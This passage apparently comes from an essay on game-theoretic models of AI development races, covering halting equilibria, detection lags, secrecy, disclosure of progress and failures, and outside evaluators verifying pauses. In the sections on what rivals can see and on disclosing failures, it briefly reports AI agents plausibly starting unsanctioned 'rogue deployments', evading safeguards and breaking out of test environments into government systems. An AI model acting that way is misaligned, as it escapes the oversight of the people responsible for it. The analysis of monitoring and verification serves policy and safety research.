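When detecting a halt takes 3.3 years, two rational firms can halt together, because waiting for proof that the other has halted is slightly worse than halting. When detection takes one year, waiting is better, so a joint halt is no longer an equilibrium. Halting first is still worse than racing, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. When detection takes six months, halting first in the hope that the rival will follow becomes better than racing.

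Monitoring thus destroys one kind of cooperation before it makes another possible, and the second kind is less dependable. If detection takes six months, the chance that two rational firms race forever could still be as high as 90 percent under the formula. Instant detection would lower this limit only to 30 percent.

In the example, this reversal affects only firms that put the chance of a rational rival between about 7 and 12 percent. Above that range, faster detection never rules out a halt. If each firm put the chance at 50 percent, six-month detection would cut the 90 percent limit to less than 1 percent.

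The trust firms need also depends on how dangerous the technology is. Lowering the hazard rate from 1 to 0.6 raises the minimum trust for a joint halt from 7 to 34 percent, because when racing is less deadly, a firm gives up more by halting while its rival continues. A joint halt can therefore be harder to reach when the danger is moderate than when it is extreme.

### If the danger outlasts the halt

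These results depend on the danger disappearing when development ends. Fudenberg and Koh also examine a technology that stays dangerous after both firms have halted. Continuing then costs a firm only the increase in a risk that it has to live with anyway. The rule for halting becomes

π₁(t, t)/π(t, t) ≤ λ′(t)/(r + λ(t)).

Even a severe hazard would never make a firm halt if it were constant, because λ′ would be 0. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level makes the race longer, since firms that already expect to lose everything have little left to protect. In the example with the shared prize, the right-hand side is at most 0.4 and the left-hand side is 0.8, so there is no longer a ceiling.

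The ceiling also no longer holds if a halted firm can restart. Firms might then race beyond τR because each threatens to resume if the other does, but the same kind of threat could also support an earlier halt.

### When hidden advances undermine a safe pace

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models reversible pauses. Each firm can develop at any speed from zero to full, and safety research advances at a constant fraction g of full speed. The disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, and its hazard rate never falls as the gap widens. A pause therefore doesn't remove the danger until safety catches up.

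Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profit at a rate of α = 20 percent and lowers its rival's at a rate of β = 10 percent. Safety advances at half of full speed, the discount rate is 15 percent, and the leader faces a constant hazard λ whenever it is ahead of safety. Two firms that start level with safety can either keep pace with it or race.

If both firms race rather than keep to a safe pace, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), or 5 percent a year. If the hazard is below 5 percent, racing is better for both, and they can't sustain a safe pace. If only one firm races, its profit grows faster by (1 − g)α, or 10 percent a year. A hazard above 10 percent therefore deters a firm from racing even if its rival would never respond.

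Between 5 and 10 percent, a firm wants to race only if its rival keeps to the safe pace for long enough, so secrecy matters in this range. Suppose each firm deploys its models after a fixed lag, and until then the models are hidden from its rival, earn no profits and create no danger. A firm can then race unnoticed for the length of the lag. The paper proves that the safe pace can survive only up to a maximum lag, and its formula for that maximum gives the following values for the example.

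| Hazard rate when ahead of safety | Longest lag that allows a safe pace |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | None |
| 5.5% | 1.0 years |
| 6% | 2.1 years |
| 8% | 8.2 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

At a hazard of 5.5 percent, keeping to the safe pace is worth 10 times current yearly profit. Racing is worth 9.5 times that profit if the rival responds at once and 18.2 times if it never does. If the rival takes a year to respond, the two options are equally attractive.

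Shortening the lag makes a safe pace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing is an equilibrium at every lag. It can't help when the firms' own losses from a disaster are too small to deter them from racing. If harm to the public were much larger than the firms' lost profits, the public would want a safe pace in many cases where the firms would not.

The assumption that models are harmless until deployment also favours secrecy. If an undeployed model could cause a disaster, a firm might expose its rival to danger long before the rival could know about it or respond.

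In *Racing to Ruin*, firms learn late that a rival has halted, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* they learn late that a rival has sped up. Either delay favours racing, but the two require different kinds of proof. A firm that has halted must show that it is no longer developing the technology, while a firm keeping to a safe pace must show how far it has got, for instance by letting an outside evaluator follow its internal research.

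A pause may also shorten the time available to respond to a violation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development when one is six months behind the other. Their computing power still doubles every six months during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed work would advance faster the longer the pause had lasted. The country behind would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it resumed at the start of the pause, but less than 6 months if it resumed two years later.

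As this window shrinks, the countries need more intensive monitoring to deter cheating. In the main example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth once the window falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19 of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 32, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the countries instead commit to matching, verified safety research, cooperation lasts until month 25. None of these measures alone would sustain the five-year pause in the proposal that Gan examines. The dates depend on assumed national payoffs and an illustrative set of growth rates, so the direction of change is more credible than the exact months.

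### Why secrecy can delay a release and prolong development

Hopenhayn and Squintani concluded that firms claim priority later when they can't see each other's progress. When stopping means halting a dangerous technology, poor information about rivals keeps firms developing for longer. These results are compatible because in both cases secrecy weakens a firm's reaction to its rival. In a preemption game, the reaction is to hurry, so hiding progress removes a reason to rush. With a dangerous technology, the useful reaction is restraint, which secrecy discourages. When firms can see what each other is doing, a firm halts because its rival has halted, or keeps to a safe pace because its rival would notice if it didn't.

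Firms in a preemption game also keep improving their technology while they wait, so a later release does not mean slower development. In the earlier illustration with continuing improvements, the secret race lasted longer on average than either visible race and ended with a more advanced invention. If the research were dangerous, and became more so as the technology advanced, the secret race would carry more risk despite its later release, unless the danger changed the firms' thresholds.

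The opposite holds if the danger comes from using the technology. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), two players gain technical knowledge at random and decide in each period whether to use the technology or keep studying it. A more capable version improves a player's chance of winning but also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt them both. Using the technology both claims the prize and creates the danger, so waiting is safe. If secrecy made the players more patient, it would give them time to make the technology safer.

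A company that develops and releases a dangerous technology could face both effects at once. It might postpone a release because it can't see that a rival is almost ready, and meanwhile keep building more powerful systems because it can't see that another rival has stopped.

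## AI developers who do not know how close their rivals are

AI companies compete to publish the scientific results their models find and to release the models themselves. The race to publish is close to the preemption games described so far, but the race to release differs from them in several ways that affect what happens when companies learn more about each other.

### Eight days with an unpublished proof

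On 18 October 2026 a model at the AI company OpenAI proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus. The Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) says that OpenAI had a computer-checked version of the proof the next day and then consulted outside experts about how to release it. OpenAI published the proof on 26 October.

This fits the single-breakthrough race well. Only one competitor can prove a conjecture first, outsiders couldn't see that OpenAI had a proof, and the maturation delay was eight days. In the earlier illustration, the delay was 1/(r + λ), where r is the discount rate and λ is the rate at which a rival makes the same breakthrough. For that formula to give eight days, the average wait for a rival's proof would have to be about eight days, which is hard to believe.

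A likelier explanation is that further work would soon have added little to the proof. The illustration assumes that a result improves at a steady pace, but once a computer has checked a proof, more work makes it easier to understand, not more correct. A company with no rivals might also have published within days, so the delay doesn't show whether OpenAI feared being beaten. A better test would compare many such delays to see whether they are shorter when other companies are working on the same problem.

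OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts the company released that day as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI asked three specialists to lead the checking and explanation of one of the other results, a disproof of a well-known hypothesis in computer science. Publishing early probably harms the public less here than in structural biology, because anyone can improve the exposition of a published proof, whereas improving a rough protein structure usually means growing new crystals.

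### Releasing a model does not end the race

*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, got access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies were still developing such models after years of releases by their rivals, so no release had ended the race. A release is more like the adoption of a new technology in Fudenberg and Tirole's original model, where the second firm to adopt also earns something.

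The second firm's earnings are harder to estimate. Hill and Stein could measure how much researchers lose by coming second in structural biology because rival teams often solved the same structure. AI models differ in quality and price as well as release date, so the effect of being first is hard to isolate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, which he heads, has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to act on its mission. If so, losing a lead is damaging but survivable, and companies should be more patient than in a winner-take-all race. But Amodei has an obvious interest in presenting his company as restrained.

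A lead could become more valuable if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, and A's research then runs twice as fast as B's. Six months later, A is ahead by nine months of work at B's pace. But if B's research also doubles in speed, B can cover the original three-month gap in about six weeks. Each company would therefore have a strong reason to find out how much the other's research has sped up.

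A can gain this advantage without releasing anything. In most preemption games a competitor earns nothing until it claims priority, but an AI company can use an unreleased model in its own research. Its release dates are therefore a poor guide to its progress.

Waiting improves a release. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues describe weeks or months of safety testing, evaluation and further development between a model's first internal use and a possible public release. Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If the safe pace is half of full speed, as assumed earlier for *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a company could use those six weeks to build a three-week lead without its rivals noticing.

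### What rivals can see

Rivals learn about unreleased models mostly when a company chooses to tell them. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions an earlier disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model and then published it. Competitors could infer that OpenAI had a model strong enough to disprove the conjecture, although they couldn't use the model themselves. Most models of races with hidden progress leave out the option to reveal progress voluntarily.

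Evidence on the gap between internal and public models is limited. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a third-party digest of METR's report, says that none of the internal models METR saw was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented ones as of 19 May. METR's access had ended on 16 March, so if the digest is right, public knowledge caught up with those models within about two months. However, a publicly documented model may not be available to the public, and METR's own summary doesn't include the comparison.

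METR is well placed to say which AI company leads and by how much, but it tried not to invite comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety. It depends on good relations with all of them.

The value of an AI company's project is partly common to all the companies and partly private to each. In a single assessment for the industry, METR concluded that internal AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which they run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. A safety problem in one company's agents is therefore a reason for the others to check their own. A company's customers, products and computing power, however, mainly affect the value of its own AI models. Because AI releases combine both kinds of value, neither the model of hidden progress nor the model of hidden failures covers the whole situation.

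### When knowing more makes rivals less careful

A company can also get ahead by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this choice. The model has no timing. Each team chooses once how careful to be, and one team then builds the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability x, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 to 1. The team with the highest x − s wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Here η measures enmity, and when it is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

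Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 2, this makes up for half of the largest possible difference in capability. As μ increases, capability matters more relative to cutting corners.

For two teams, Armstrong and colleagues find the following safety levels, each of which has an upper limit of 1:

- If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose μ/(2η).
- If each knows only its own capability, it chooses x/(1 + η).
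- If both capabilities are known and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses Δ/η and wins.

The last formula comes from the weaker team's incentive to overtake. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, so it chooses a safety level of 0.4. To draw level, the weaker team would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, and winning would then be worth 0.2. Losing to the leader is also worth 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4), so the weaker team has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose any higher safety level, the weaker team would overtake it.

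The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity (η) | Importance of capability (μ) | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The risk rises when developers go from knowing nothing to knowing their own capability. If they also learn their rival's capability, the risk can rise or fall, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge when they compare the cases. In the third row, it falls from 56 to 42 percent. Their conclusion that more information increases the danger therefore does not always hold.

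When capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams also take large risks if their capabilities are close. As μ, the importance of capability, increases, teams are less likely to be close, but the chance that both are weak becomes small much sooner. Making capabilities public is therefore more dangerous than keeping them private when μ is large.

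Public capabilities are more dangerous when there are more competitors. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 4, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 12 to 27 percent if capabilities are public. If they are private, the risk falls slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak.

The safest case in the table, where teams don't know their own capabilities, has little practical use. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI developers were effectively in this position because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Companies now test their AI systems extensively. In this model, a team learns from such testing only how likely it is to win, which can tempt a weak team to take more risks. Real tests also show what a system might do wrong, so a company that stopped testing would probably not become safer.

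### When luck can decide the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this. In their model two states develop a dangerous military technology, and a state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−md)).

The number m is the race's decisiveness. A state ahead by 0.5 wins 73 percent of the time if m is 2 and 98 percent of the time if m is 8.

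Decisiveness matters most when the rivals are level. If both states know that their capabilities are equal, the equilibrium conditions of the model give a safety level of

s = 2/(mη),

again with an upper limit of 1. With enmity at 1, each state takes full precautions if m is 2, half if m is 4, and a quarter if m is 8. The chance of disaster rises from zero to 50 and then 75 percent. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners buys only a small improvement in the odds and isn't worth the danger.

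Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publicly known capabilities are safer than private ones unless the race is highly decisive. Openness lowers the risk when rivals are far apart, because they learn they needn't compete so hard. It raises the risk when they are close, but only slightly if neither can gain much by cutting corners. In the example they plot, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, openness becomes riskier than secrecy once m, the decisiveness of the race, passes 6. At that level, a state ahead by 0.5 wins 95 percent of the time.

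AI releases haven't been nearly that decisive so far, since several companies have stayed in the race. If automated research let small leads grow quickly, releases could become more decisive, and it could become more dangerous to tell close rivals that they are close.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider technologies that the loser tests too. This is closer to AI, because every company that runs a powerful model could cause an accident. Let γ be the winner's share of the responsibility for safety. If the states know no capabilities and would not have chosen full safety anyway, their safety level is multiplied by

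1 − (1 − γ)η.

If responsibility is split equally and enmity is 0.9, safety falls by 45 percent. Each state suffers the full competitive disadvantage of its precautions, but those precautions now prevent only part of the danger.

The paper illustrates the theory with Cold War cases. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States hurried its delayed programme and had a satellite in orbit within four months. This fits the prediction for close rivals that can see each other's progress, although it is evidence about speed, not safety.

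In the same period, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's production of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961, when it learned of its mistake, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a case of private information, but Khrushchev both kept the true number secret and boasted about production, which suggests that a claim nobody can check may do more harm than silence.

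Rivals can also be unsure whether the technology will work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, with an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing rational under a wider range of conditions. An announcement of progress can remove that uncertainty, so it may encourage racing even if rivals learn nothing about their relative positions.

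In all three models, each side chooses only once, so a company that cuts corners never has to worry that its rival will see this and do the same. Real companies make such choices repeatedly, and their restraint may then depend on whether they can see what the others are doing, as it does in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. This is the main reason not to read the three models as a general case for secrecy.

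### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety rules already take rivals' actions into account. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that lists dangerous capabilities and commits the company to restricting or withholding models that have them. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), an anonymous critique, reports that OpenAI added a clause allowing it to lower its requirements if a rival releases first. The clause's effect depends on its exact conditions, such as whether the rival's model must be dangerous and poorly protected.

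A clause of this kind responds to a release, which everyone can see, so a rumour about a rival's hidden progress wouldn't trigger it. The clause could either delay releases or hasten them. A company that can follow quickly loses less by being second, so it has less reason to rush. But if several companies adopted such clauses, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them, and the next release could lower it again.

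The AI Downside also points out that each company writes its own framework, judges its own compliance and can revise the rules. An outsider may therefore be unable to tell whether a company lowered its safeguards because a rival had really changed the risks. An independent check of the rival's safeguards and a public notice whenever a company uses the clause would make the clause harder to use as an excuse.

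### Disclosing progress

Anthropic gave a reason for not disclosing progress when it let METR measure how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

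The redactions separate details of a method, which help rivals copy it, from statements about how far a company has got, which mainly help rivals judge how hard to compete. A company can publish its progress without revealing its methods, but the wording still matters. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. In the private version of the report, Anthropic put the speedup at just below two times and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

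Openness about progress is most useful when it corrects an exaggerated fear of a rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who later wrote that he would have done nothing to help build the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. A company that learns it is far ahead can take more time over safety, provided it can respond if a rival catches up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* adds that a laggard that is moderately adversarial or not very capable will hold off on using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

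Openness is most likely to speed up releases when the companies turn out to be close, or when a newcomer can release before an established leader reacts. An evaluator can't avoid this by announcing only the reassuring cases. Suppose two teams compete as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, with μ at 2, and an evaluator reports the gap in capability only if it is larger than 1, which happens a quarter of the time. When the evaluator reports nothing, both teams can infer that the gap is no larger than 1, and the gap they should expect on average falls from 0.67 to 0.44.

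Reporting rules would work better if they fixed in advance what companies must report and when. METR designed its industry review to be repeated periodically rather than tied to releases, so a new report needn't mean that a release is coming. A rule that made companies publish safety evidence shortly before each release would warn rivals that one was coming. A company could instead give the evidence to a regulator in confidence before the release and publish it on release day.

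Outside evaluators can also learn about a developer's progress without revealing it to rivals. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot with METR and three other organisations. The assessors work on site in a secure environment, under rules about conflicts of interest and publication. Because METR has access to several companies, it could in principle confirm that each is keeping to a safe pace without telling any of them how far the others have got. METR would need very good security, because anyone seeking information about the companies' progress would have reason to target it.

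### Disclosing failures and safety findings

The earlier results on sharing failures are mixed, and they concern failures that show a project may be worthless. But an AI company that finds its agents evading a safeguard will usually try to fix the problem, and if it shares what it learns, other companies can look for the same problem in their own systems. Those companies may release sooner because they know how to fix it, but their releases should be safer.

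AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting and independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in regulation. The committee says AI agents have already broken out of test environments and gained access to government systems.

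If a company finds a serious danger during testing and quietly withholds its model, incident reports may not reveal the danger, because there may have been no incident. Rivals see only that the company has released nothing. A rival with a similar model may then release first because it missed the danger. This is the winner's curse again, except that the public also suffers from the mistake. Requiring companies to report why they have withheld a finished model would address this problem more directly than requiring them to announce release plans.

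Companies may resist disclosing failures, since a safety warning can help their competitors. If regulators rewarded disclosure, as Bobtcheff and colleagues propose, an evaluator with access to the model could supply the necessary proof of a failure.

Safety findings can also reveal progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold for the automation of AI research. Rivals can infer that these models may be very useful for building better ones. A report that users can bypass a safeguard reveals much less. Regulators could therefore share reports of failed safeguards quickly and widely, while treating findings about dangerous capabilities with the same care as other news about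 progress.

### Showing that a company has stopped

Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In November he wrote that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, and proposed slowing it instead, with limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

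A company can in one respect disclose a halt more easily than progress, because proof that it has stopped reveals little about its methods or how far it had got. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence therefore applies much less to proof of a halt.

A company can develop and use models internally, so a lack of new releases doesn't prove that it has stopped or slowed down. Occasional reviews are also too slow. METR's first review covered four weeks ending in mid-March 2026, and METR tentatively planned another for late 2026. A company that resumed work in between could have gone unnoticed for months, but the bounds in *Racing to Ruin* become reassuring only when detection takes days. Amodei proposes evaluators who work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees. They could notice a change much sooner, but they would also need to be free to report it quickly.

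METR's pilot also let a company leave at any point before it approved the use of its private information, and METR would not tell the public. METR offered this to persuade companies to take part in an untested process. In an agreement to halt, the same term would be dangerous, because rivals couldn't tell a silent departure from continued compliance. Evaluators should therefore confirm on a fixed schedule, perhaps weekly, that the halt is still in force. A missing confirmation would then serve as a warning to everyone, even if the company had stopped the evaluators from explaining why.

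This works only for companies that take part. Londono (2026) notes in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, which the White House and some of the leading AI companies released in October 2026, is voluntary. If two companies proved to each other that they had halted, they still wouldn't know whether a third company that allowed no inspections had halted too.
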